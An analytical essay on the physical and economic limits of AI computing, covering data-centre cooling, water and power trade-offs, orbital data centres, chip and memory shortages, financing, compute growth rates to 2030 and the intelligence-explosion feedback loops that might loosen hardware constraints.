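Water has a specific heat of about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree. For a 130 kW rack whose coolant warms by 10 °C:

mass flow = 130,000 / (4,186 × 10) ≈ 3.1 kg per second

A pipe a few centimetres wide can carry the roughly 3 litres of water per second needed to cool the rack. Air has a specific heat of about 1,005 J/(kg·K), so cooling the same rack with the same temperature rise would take 12.9 kg of air per second. A cubic metre of air weighs only about 1.2 kg, so this is nearly 11 m³ per second, or 3,500 times the volume of the water. The air would have to move at about 8 metres per second to pass through a rack front of 1.3 m².

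| Rack | Heat | Water needed (kg per second) | Air needed (m³ per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of typical racks in a 2026 survey | 11 kW | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 72 chips | 130 kW | 3.1 | 10.8 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin, 72 chips | 227 kW | 5.4 | 18.8 |
| Projected AI racks | 600 kW | 14.3 | 49.8 |

A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed. A Blackwell rack would need 12 times as much air as the survey's average rack, and pushing 12 times as much air through the same rack would take about 1,700 times the fan power. Letting the air warm by 20 °C instead of 10 °C would halve the required airflow, but it would still be six times the average rack's.

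The survey figure comes from the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, in which Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked hundreds of operators about their most common racks. Only 24% of operators had any rack of 30 kW or more, so most existing data centres could not take AI racks without new cooling. The Vera Rubin figure is the cooling capacity per rack in Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, so the rack itself may draw less. The projection is the top of the 500 to 600 kW range in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026).

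Liquid cooling at the chip can still improve a lot. Zhang and colleagues cite a laboratory device with tiny water channels that removed 3,000 watts of heat per cm², 40 times what the B200 produces per cm² on average. Small areas of a chip run much hotter than the average, and the device is not a commercial product, but heat at the chip's surface seems unlikely to stop the next few generations of chips.

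### Warmer coolant

A data centre whose chips can run on warmer coolant needs its chillers less often. When the air outside is 35 °C, for example, a dry cooler can supply coolant at 45 °C but not at 25 °C.

Nvidia designed its Rubin racks for coolant that enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C, according to the company's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. Earlier racks used liquid to cool only their main chips and air to cool the rest, but Rubin racks have no fans. IBM had already used 60 °C coolant in a prototype supercomputer in Zurich 16 years earlier, according to TechRadar.

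Zhang and colleagues simulated liquid cooling with weather data from 57 cities. Cooling towers could work without chillers at least 99.5% of the time in every climate zone if the coolant entered the racks at 33 °C, while dry coolers needed coolant at 49 °C to do the same. At 45 °C, the coolant temperature for Nvidia's Rubin, dry coolers could go without chillers that often on 77% of the world's land. Nvidia's estimate that some climates need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year is therefore plausible, though the hottest sites would need them more often.

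Warmer coolant makes chips run hotter, and hotter chips leak more current. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) counts this wasted power as power for computing, so a site's PUE can improve even when its total power use rises. For example, a site that uses 100 MW for its equipment and 9 MW for everything else has a PUE of 1.09. If warmer coolant raises the equipment's use to 103 MW and cuts the rest to 7 MW, the PUE improves to 1.07, but the site draws 1 MW more.

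Using measurements from current chips, Zhang and colleagues looked for the coolant temperature that minimised total energy use at a site with cooling towers. They found it was 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. Nvidia says Rubin chips keep their full performance with coolant at 45 °C, but this doesn't show how much more power they draw than with cooler coolant.

### Water or electricity

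Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules. A site that got rid of 1 GW entirely by evaporation would therefore use:

water per day = (10⁹ × 86,400) / (2.4 × 10⁶) ≈ 36 million kg = 36,000 m³

That is about 1% of New York City's average daily supply, or 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of heat. Towers use less water in cool weather, when the air carries away some heat without evaporation, and more when chillers add their own heat. Operators also have to drain some water to stop minerals building up. Zhang and colleagues' simulations gave 0.38 to 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour, depending on the climate and the coolant temperature.

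Dry coolers use almost no water, but they need more electricity in hot weather, when the grid is also under the most strain. Ren, Islam and Wierman (2026), in *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers*, describe a simulated dry-cooled site in Virginia or Texas with an annual PUE below 1.05. For months in summer, its hourly PUE was often above 1.15 for 5 to 12 hours a day.

A site's power connection must be large enough for the hour of highest demand. Ren and colleagues cite a technology company's report that evaporative cooling cut peak PUE from 1.35 to 1.10 in a Central European climate. On a 1 GW connection, that would raise the power available for computing equipment from 741 MW to 909 MW. The extra 168 MW could run another 92,000 B200s at 1.83 kW each.

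Ren and colleagues estimate that using evaporative cooling instead of dry cooling at every US data centre built after 2023 could free more than 10 to 30 GW for computing by 2030. This is a generous upper estimate because it assumes high growth and available water at every site. Racks that use warm coolant, such as Rubin, should also narrow the gap between evaporative and dry cooling.

An operator could also install more chips than the site can run on the hottest afternoons. A 1 GW site with a PUE of 1.05 can supply 952 MW to its computing equipment. If the PUE rises to 1.15 for eight hours a day over four months, the site has to cut its computing by about 9% during those hours, which is only about 1% over the year. The rest of the time, it could run 9% more chips than a site designed for the worst hour. Ren and colleagues warn that slowing servers this often makes the service worse for customers.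 Research agents and small experiments would suffer less because they can pause or move.

### Measured efficiency and water use

Donnellan and colleagues found an average PUE of 1.52 in 2026, against 2.50 in 2007. Many of the data centres in their survey are old, and new ones routinely reach 1.3 or better. The largest operators do better still. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, collected figures from companies' sustainability reports for 2024, and estimated some of the missing ones:

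| US data centres of | PUE | Water consumed (litres per kWh of computing) |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology company 1 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Large technology company 2 | 1.16 | 0.38 |
| Large technology company 3 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| Large technology company 4 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Large technology company 5 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Seven companies that rent out space | 1.23–1.46 | 0.06–1.28 |

The trade-off between water and electricity use barely shows in these averages. The third company has both a low PUE and low water use, probably because location and building design matter so much. The trade-off is clearer within a single company, whose mostly dry-cooled site in Nevada had an average PUE 6% to 10% higher than another of its sites, which relies on evaporation.

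Data centres can use less water at little extra cost. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a Californian case in which a switch to dry cooling saved 12,900 m³ of water a month and raised total costs by 0.7%. In a two-year trial by a US government laboratory, a system that combined wet and dry cooling cut water use from 1.27 to 0.70 litres per kilowatt-hour without using more energy. Both results depend on the local climate.

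### Water disputes and overheating

Water utilities have to build pipes and treatment plants for the hottest day, when a data centre often uses six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times. Although Han and colleagues expect data centres to use only about 1% of the water that US public systems withdraw in 2030, they calculate that US data centres could need 2.6 to 5.5 million m³ a day of new capacity by then if the centres keep using water as they did in 2024.

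Most water systems are small, so one data centre can take all of a town's spare capacity. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used 29% of the city's water in 2021. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for about 23,000 m³ a day, and a representative of the water authority replied, "we just don't have the water". According to county records in Virginia, supplying one planned site in full would limit development elsewhere in the area.

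Money can solve some of these problems, but slowly. An Indiana district is spending more than $1 billion on water and wastewater works, partly to supply 30,000 m³ a day to a technology company's data centre. The company will get about a third of the new supply, and a third of the cost would be around 1% of what a gigawatt site costs to build and equip. But the work takes about six years, and Han and colleagues say the data centre may not be able to run at full capacity until the water arrives in 2031. Finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years.

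Local opposition can also block a site with enough water. Voters in 10 US states backed restrictions on data centres on 3 November 2026, according to *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026).

Cooling failures have shut down data centres. In July 2022, when temperatures in Britain passed 40 °C for the first time, cooling systems failed at London data centres used by Google and Oracle. In November 2025, during cold weather, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading on the CME futures exchange for about ten hours. Such failures are fairly rare, and Donnellan and colleagues found that power problems remain the leading cause of major outages.

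### Whether cooling is a limit of its own

A company with enough electricity can cool almost any number of chips, because it can use chillers where water is scarce and the air is hot. For most sites, cooling therefore adds cost and reduces the power left for chips. If chillers raise a site's peak PUE from 1.10 to 1.35, for example, it can run 18% less computing, which is a serious loss but much smaller than one year's growth in AI computing.

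A shortage of water can still rule out particular places, especially those that are also short of power. Han and colleagues cite a consultancy's projection that within five years water will matter more than power in choosing sites. That seems too pessimistic for new AI data centres, since Rubin's coolant is warm enough for dry cooling in most of the world. The projection is more plausible for sites that have already planned their power supply around evaporative cooling. If such a site loses its water, it has to run fewer chips or find more electricity, which can take years.

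### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to avoid disputes over land, water and the grid by putting chips on satellites. In some orbits solar panels are almost always in sunlight. But there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. A flat panel that radiates from both sides loses:

power = 2 × emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴

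At 300 K (27 °C), a panel with an emissivity of 0.9, meaning it radiates 90% as much heat as a perfect radiator, loses about 0.83 kW per square metre. Radiating a gigawatt therefore takes 1.2 million m² of panel, about 170 football pitches. Saxena reports an industry figure of 13,000 square feet per megawatt, which gives the same area.

Hotter panels can be much smaller because the heat they radiate rises with the fourth power of their absolute temperature. At 80 °C a square metre of panel radiates 1.6 kW, which nearly halves the area needed. Sunlight and heat from the Earth also warm the panels, so real ones must be larger than the formula implies.

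A radiator's weight matters as well as its area. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes a 6 m² radiator weighing 5 kg that would remove about 2 kW from electronics at 80 °C. That is very light for its size, and nobody has flown it. At the same ratio, the radiators for a gigawatt would weigh 2,500 tonnes. Launch prices run from $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*, so launching them alone would cost about $4 billion to $7 billion. At $200 per kilogram, the price at which Google thinks orbital computing could become feasible around 2035, launching them would cost $500 million.

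#### Projects so far

Nobody has come close to running a megawatt of computing in orbit, let alone a gigawatt. The start-up Starcloud put one H100 into orbit in November 2025 and ran a language model on it. In August 2026 it raised another $250 million (Jewett, 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*).

On 1 October 2026, Google launched a test satellite carrying four of its TPU chips and solar panels that supply about 1 kW. The chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time because of heat, and the radiators are among the heaviest parts, according to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the laser links between them.

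SpaceX has much larger plans, and in November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed it to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to refuse, partly because of the risk of collisions. The licence is weak evidence that the plan will work, because the FCC did not judge whether it was commercially viable.

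Each Starmind satellite would have 110 m² of double-sided radiators and use up to 250 kW, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* gives the average power use as 175 kW. If each side has 110 m², the formula shows that the panels would have to be at about 80 °C to radiate 175 kW and about 113 °C to radiate 250 kW, even if they absorbed no heat from the Sun or the Earth. Since Rubin's coolant leaves the rack at 55 °C on the ground, SpaceX would have to run its chips hotter, fit larger radiators or use power to run heat pumps.

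A gigawatt of orbital computing would take about 5,700 satellites at 175 kW each. SpaceX expects to launch the first in 2027, but the licence gives it until November 2033. Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, reports that Elon Musk wants SpaceX to launch its Starship rocket 30 times a day by 2030. The company's record is 165 orbital launches in a year. Orbital computing is therefore very unlikely to add much capacity before the 2030s.

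Even if SpaceX solves the heat problem, its satellites will need the same scarce components as data centres on the ground. The computer that Nvidia announced in December 2026 for Starmind holds 72 Rubin chips, as many as a rack on Earth. Launching these chips would increase the world's computing capacity only if they would otherwise have gone unused for lack of power.

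## Which limit binds first, from 2023 to 2030

The computing capacity that comes into use in a year depends on whichever is scarcer, chips or powered and cooled sites, and any surplus of the other waits for the next year:

new capacity in use = min (chips delivered + chips left over, sites finished + sites left over)

Suppose that in one year factories deliver chips that need 15 GW of site power, but builders finish sites for only 12 GW. The next year, factories deliver chips that need 20 GW, and builders finish sites for 26 GW.

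| | Chips available | Sites available | Put into use | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 15 GW | 12 GW | 12 GW | 3 GW of chips |
| Year 2 | 20 + 3 = 23 GW | 26 GW | 23 GW | 3 GW of sites |

In the first year, another gigawatt of sites would have let a gigawatt of chips start running a year sooner, while more chips would have sat unused. In the second year, extra sites would have stood empty, but extra chips could have been used at once. Idle chips cost more than idle sites because the racks for a gigawatt cost about $19 billion and the buildings about $10 billion, and chips lose value as better ones appear. A company that can't match the two exactly therefore has reason to finish its sites early.

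The formula applies to each company separately, so the industry can be short of both chips and sites at once. If one company has 3 GW of chips and 2 GW of sites, and another has 2 GW of chips and 3 GW of sites, they have 5 GW of each between them but can run only 4 GW. The first company's chief executive could report a power shortage and the second's a chip shortage, and both would be right. If the first company rented the second's spare site capacity, they could run all 5 GW.

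The slowest-growing input is not always the one that binds. AI uses a small share of the world's electricity, so its own supply can grow much faster than the total for as long as it can take power from other uses or claim most of the new supply. This is possible even if total energy capacity grows by only 15% a year, the rate a Stanford course page cites in calling energy AI's bottleneck.

### The scarcest input since 2023

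Finished chips were the scarcest input in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's quarterly sales of H100s rose from about 57,000 at the start of that year to 422,000 at the end, and buyers still wanted more. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the shortage was in packaging and would ease in about a year and a half. The packaging lines stayed almost full until early 2025, about as long as he had predicted. In 2024 Epoch AI named packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the two limits on chip production.

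During 2025 some of the largest buyers ran out of places to put their chips. Around the start of November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that his problem was "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", because Microsoft lacked finished buildings with power. In early 2026 someone at a semiconductor company said many AI projects were waiting for reliable electricity, not chips, according to Mint's *Is cheap energy the key to China gaining AI supremacy?*.

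It is hard to tell how common it was for chips to wait for buildings, because Epoch AI doesn't know whether installation took closer to one quarter or two. If it took one, chips with the computing power of about 4 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025 but were not yet running. If it took two, the figure was about 8 million. A one-quarter delay could be ordinary shipping and installation, while a two-quarter delay would suggest that many chips were waiting for buildings.

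By spring 2026 chips were scarce again, this time because of memory. The three HBM makers had sold out, rental prices for AI chips were rising, and AI companies were limiting how much their subscribers could use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that rapid growth had sharply raised the company's need for computing power, according to a New York Times report quoted in Parekh's *AI*. In October TSMC's staff reported good progress at customers' data centres, and in November Nvidia's customers still wanted more chips than it could supply.

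A developer in the United States without a site in late 2026 still faced years of waiting for a grid connection. But memory was probably the tighter limit for the industry as a whole, because companies with powered sites were competing for chips that manufacturers could not produce any faster.

### China has power without enough chips

China is short of chips but has plenty of power. It added more than 500 GW of generating capacity in 2025, bringing its total to about 3,800 GW, over twice America's, according to Mint. The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* reports that China plans to add another 1,500 GW by 2030.

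Much of China's new computing is going to Inner Mongolia, where wind and coal power are plentiful. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on the Financial Times and SemiAnalysis, counts 89 data centres running or planned in the city of Ulanqab. Electricity there costs about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price in Beijing. Builders typically finish a new data centre in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States. Even so, China has about 24 GW of data-centre capacity of all kinds, while the United States has 56 GW.

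Huawei's site at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, shows how much the chips matter. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, along with company disclosures. The comparison with Colossus 2 uses Epoch AI's projection of 1.1 million H100e for that site:

| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
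| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100e | about 1.1 million H100e |
| Power per H100e | 2,100 watts | 860 watts |

Colossus 2 has less than six times Horinger's power but about 14 times its computing capacity. The rest of the difference comes from the chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, which matches the last row. With Nvidia's chips, Horinger could provide about 200,000 H100e from the same electricity.

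Horinger also appears to have room for more chips. Its substation can supply 304 MW, and operators in the surrounding district have reportedly filled only about 76% of their rack space. Racks can be empty for other reasons, such as weak local demand, but Világgazdaság reports that the price of renting chips in China is rising, which points to a shortage of chips.

Epoch AI expects one more building at Horinger to open in December 2026 and another, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, in early 2028. The second would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, because each 950DT counts as about half an H100. H100e probably understates the chip's value for running agents, which depends heavily on memory. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs elsewhere in Inner Mongolia to run its models, and that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can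 make.

China has a larger AI site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts a campus that ByteDance may be using at 123,000 H100e on 221 MW. That is about a ninth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, gets poor yields on large AI dies. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascend chips, or roughly 550,000 H100e, which is 4% of what the world added that year. The gap may widen as Chinese companies use up the foreign memory they stockpiled. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would give Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output of computing power.

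Imports would change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if China could buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, it would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. China could probably power them without much trouble.

### Why measured growth rates differ

Published growth rates for AI computing range from about 2.3 to 4.6 times a year, mostly because they measure different things:

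| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the largest single site, since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Compute sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| World computing capacity, year to late 2026 | 2.6× | 9 months |
| Compute sold each quarter, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Compute at the largest single site, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| OpenAI's computing capacity, 2023–2025 | 4.1× | 6 months |
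| World capacity to run agents, year to late 2026 | 4.6× | 5 months |

The two estimates of growth in quarterly sales differ because they start at different dates. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived, and Epoch AI finds growth of about 2.5 times a year since then. Its earlier estimate of 3.3 times a year includes the 2023 surge. Epoch AI described that estimate as growth in total available capacity, but Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that it came from a trend fitted to quarterly sales.

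After a surge in sales, the total stock of chips grows faster than yearly sales for a while, because the old stock is small. In 2025 sales, measured in H100e, were 2.7 times the previous year's, yet the stock tripled, from about 7 million H100e to 20 million. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times the 13 million H100e added in 2025, they would add another 33 million and bring the stock to 53 million, 2.7 times its level a year earlier. With another year of the same sales growth, the stock would grow 2.6 times, as the two growth rates gradually converge.

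The largest site's compute and power depend on how far companies concentrate their chips, so they can grow faster or slower than the world total. Compute at the largest site grew by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by a factor of 2.3, so computing capacity per watt grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Agent capacity grew even faster because newer chips and software have improved text generation by more than the increase in the chips' rated arithmetic speed.

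The record for compute may soon grow more slowly. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed plans for a Meta site, Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. If the record doubled every seven months from its May 2026 level of 760,000, it would reach about 5 million by then. Companies could still announce a bigger site or expand a planned one, but they would have to act quickly.

### How a laboratory outgrows the world

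OpenAI's computing capacity has grown faster than the world's because OpenAI has taken a larger share of the total. A laboratory can keep doing this for a limited time:

share after t years = starting share × (laboratory's growth / world's growth)^t

A laboratory with 10% of the world's stock that grows fourfold a year while the world grows 2.5-fold gains 60% in share each year. Its share goes from 10% to 16%, 26%, 41% and 66%, and it would hold everything after:

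t = ln(1 / 0.10) / ln(4 / 2.5) ≈ 4.9 years

No laboratory would acquire all of the world's chips, since rivals and other industries would outbid it for the last ones. If it stopped at half of the world's stock, its capacity could grow faster than the world's for 3.4 years, and only as fast after that. Over three years, fourfold annual growth multiplies capacity by 64 and 2.5-fold annual growth by about 16, so the slowdown would leave an automated research programme with about a quarter of the chips it would have had if fourfold growth had continued.

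OpenAI was close to this starting point at the end of 2025, with 11% to 15% of the AI compute in operation. Anthropic had 7% to 10%. The five largest laboratories together had 38% to 51%, depending on how long chips take to install. If all five increased their compute fourfold a year from a combined 38%, they would use up the world's supply in about two years.

AI laboratories also have to get their chips from other companies. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta need much of theirs to choose advertisements and posts, and the cloud businesses have other customers. Even so, a laboratory that can pay more will often get the compute. OpenAI told investors to expect data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that reaching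 12 GW would require capacity to grow about 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 GW in 2025. If chips also became 1.4 times as efficient each year, OpenAI's computing capacity would grow about 3.5-fold a year.

Once the laboratories can't take a larger share, they can keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry does. Chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so spending would have to roughly triple every year. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Tripling every year would bring that to about $9 trillion in 2029, nearly a tenth of the world's economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the economy dramatically.

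### Whether money is the limit

The Information presents capital, rather than computing hardware, as the main bottleneck in building AI data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost at up to $50 billion per gigawatt, and meeting the 156 GW of demand that McKinsey projects by 2030 would cost almost $7 trillion. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. Such companies must raise money long before they receive rent, so a shortage of capital affects them more than it affects Google or Microsoft.

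Anthropic's case suggests that money was not yet the main limit in 2026. It announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. A company set up for the purpose can borrow $34.5 billion, buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Five data-centre projects borrowed another $15.2 billion to build sites with 1.43 GW of power for computing equipment.

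Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised lenders it would cover most of any loss on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stops paying. Google gave similar support to the data-centre projects. Most of the guaranteed TPU debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are last in line for repayment. Paying the higher rate on the guaranteed $30 billion would cost at most about $825 million more a year. Anthropic could easily afford that with revenue running at $47 billion a year by May 2026, though lenders might have refused to lend so much without a guarantee.

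The guarantors' own finances are tightening. Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. From then on, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep expanding at the same rate.

AI companies also have to order capacity before they know how much they will need. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that one to two years ahead "the range of outcomes starts to be really, really wide", 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reports. A data centre takes about that long to build. If demand falls short, the company still has to pay rent on the capacity it ordered, so money could become the binding constraint within months of a serious shortfall, whereas shortages of chips and power take years to develop or ease.

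### The argument that longer waits slow growth

Even with willing lenders, larger projects take longer. Epoch AI matches the amount a laboratory invests in compute with the slowest thing it needs at that scale:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
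| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expanding an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The wait grows by four to five years as investment rises from $30 million to $300 billion. That is four tenfold increases, which gives the estimate of one more year for each. Investors who committed a trillion dollars today would wait only once, but if they invest in steps, as Epoch AI expects, they will wait at every step.

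OpenAI's spending on compute grew by a factor of about 2.2 between mid-2024 and mid-2025, a rate that gives a tenfold increase every 2.9 years. As a simplified example, if each further tenfold increase takes a year longer than the one before, annual growth falls to a factor of 1.8 during the next increase and 1.6 during the one after. Training runs could keep growing at the old rate for a year or two if OpenAI gave them a larger share of its chips.

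Spending has sped up so far. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic also borrowed for its new sites before most of its revenue arrived.

These facts weaken the argument's claim about cautious investors, but its claim about construction has hardly been tested. Laboratories have grown by renting chips and sites that other companies had already ordered. They will depend more on new factories when they can't expand their share any further. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in quarterly sales has slowed since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

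### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several limits would allow in 2030:

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Minimum time for successive training steps | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

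It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, about 5,000 times the size of the one that produced Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model in 2024. It predicted that power would become the limit first, followed by chips.

The forecast of power for AI was too low. It projected campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, but New Carlisle passed 1 GW in 2026. It also projected that AI capacity in the United States would grow by about 47% a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to less than 10 GW at the end of 2026. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI give OpenAI and Anthropic alone a combined 10 to 12 GW by then, most of it probably in the United States.

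Total US data centre capacity grew about as expected. Growth of 15% a year from 40 GW in 2024 gives roughly 55 GW in autumn 2026, close to the 56 GW that SemiAnalysis counts, though the two may define capacity slightly differently. AI capacity exceeded the forecast largely because its share of the total grew.

The chip forecast also looks safe. At 30% of peak speed, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 39 million H100e for 100 days. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and then by only 50% a year, the world would still have about 450 million H100e by the end of 2030, before subtracting worn-out chips. A laboratory with a tenth of them could do the run in 100 days with nearly all its chips, or in 300 days with a third of them.

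Training runs have grown less than the hardware would allow. As of spring 2026, the largest run Epoch AI knew of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. The record would have to grow about threefold a year from that run to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. That is slower than the fourfold annual growth used in the forecast, but companies have other uses for their chips. They also keep many recent training runs secret.

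#### Extending the growth to 2030

The forecast expected power to run short before chips, and events so far don't settle the matter. One way to look ahead is to ask what 2.5-fold growth in sales would require, if computing per watt keeps improving by 1.4 times a year. The power needed for each year's new chips would then grow about 1.8-fold a year:

| Year | New compute (million H100e) | Site power for it (GW) |
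|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 15 |
| 2026 | 33 | 27 |
| 2027 | 81 | 48 |
| 2028 | 200 | 85 |
| 2029 | 510 | 150 |
| 2030 | 1,270 | 270 |

Chips and power would both probably fall short around 2028 or 2029. Half of the EUV machines that ASML plans to build through 2028 could print chips for 45 to 100 GW a year by then, on top of what older machines print. The total power in the table would pass McKinsey's 156 GW during 2028 and reach about 600 GW in 2030. The highest forecast that Mint cites is 327 GW, from the research organisation RAND. Growth of 2.5 times a year is therefore very unlikely to last until 2030.

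Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, expects memory and logic chips to run short before power. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with him, quotes him as expecting no problem supplying power in the United States, where he thinks about 20 GW can be added a year. That would cover most of the new capacity in the 2026 row but well under half of that in the 2027 row. Chips can therefore run short before power worldwide only if growth slows or companies build much more capacity outside the United States.

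Companies are already building abroad. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates will have 2 million H100e at the start of 2028, more than any site in the world had in 2026. Companies can ship chips to wherever there is power, subject to export rules, but only a handful of factories make HBM. Memory and advanced logic are therefore more likely than power to limit the world's total AI compute until about 2028, while power determines where the chips go and which companies fall behind. After 2028 it is much less certain which limit will bind first, because new memory factories will have opened and the sites where power is easiest to get will be taken.

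### What slower growth would do to capability forecasts

Slower growth in compute would also delay the dates by which AI is forecast to reach given capabilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, models this delay using METR's measure of the length of task that an AI system can complete. This length and the compute used for AI both grew at fairly steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, more compute also leads to better algorithms, because researchers can run more experiments. If growth in compute slows, growth in task length therefore slows in proportion.

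For example, suppose task length doubles every 131 days while a laboratory's compute grows fourfold a year. If compute growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, the logarithm of the annual growth factor falls by about a third, and each doubling takes 198 days. Ten doublings then take 5.4 years instead of 3.6.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied their model to OpenAI's own projections of its compute. In their projection, AI systems that complete month-long tasks 80% of the time arrive about seven years later than they would if the past trend continued. The result depends on two quantities having grown together, which makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from that of extra researchers and money. The model also assumes there is no software intelligence explosion, so it can't show whether automated research would make up for the missing chips.

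## Whether automated research can loosen its own hardware limits

The seven-year delay in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's projection takes the supply of chips as given. But AI that can do research could also help to design better chips, and later to build the factories that make them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress:

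- Software: AI improves training methods, data and agents, and the better AI finds further improvements.
- Chip technology: AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Existing factories then turn out more powerful chips, which run more and better AI researchers.
- Chip production: AI and robots do the work of building and running chip factories, from mining the raw materials to operating the machines, so the number of chips grows.

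| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about 3 months) | 50% |
| Chip technology | Changing the factories and printing new chips (many months) | 65% |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | 80% |

The last column gives Forethought's very rough odds that progress would keep speeding up once AI did all the work. The slowest loop has the best odds because twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots, while ideas for better software get harder to find. For chip technology, Forethought says each doubling of research inputs has historically led to roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. Those inputs include laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, so AI researchers alone would achieve less.

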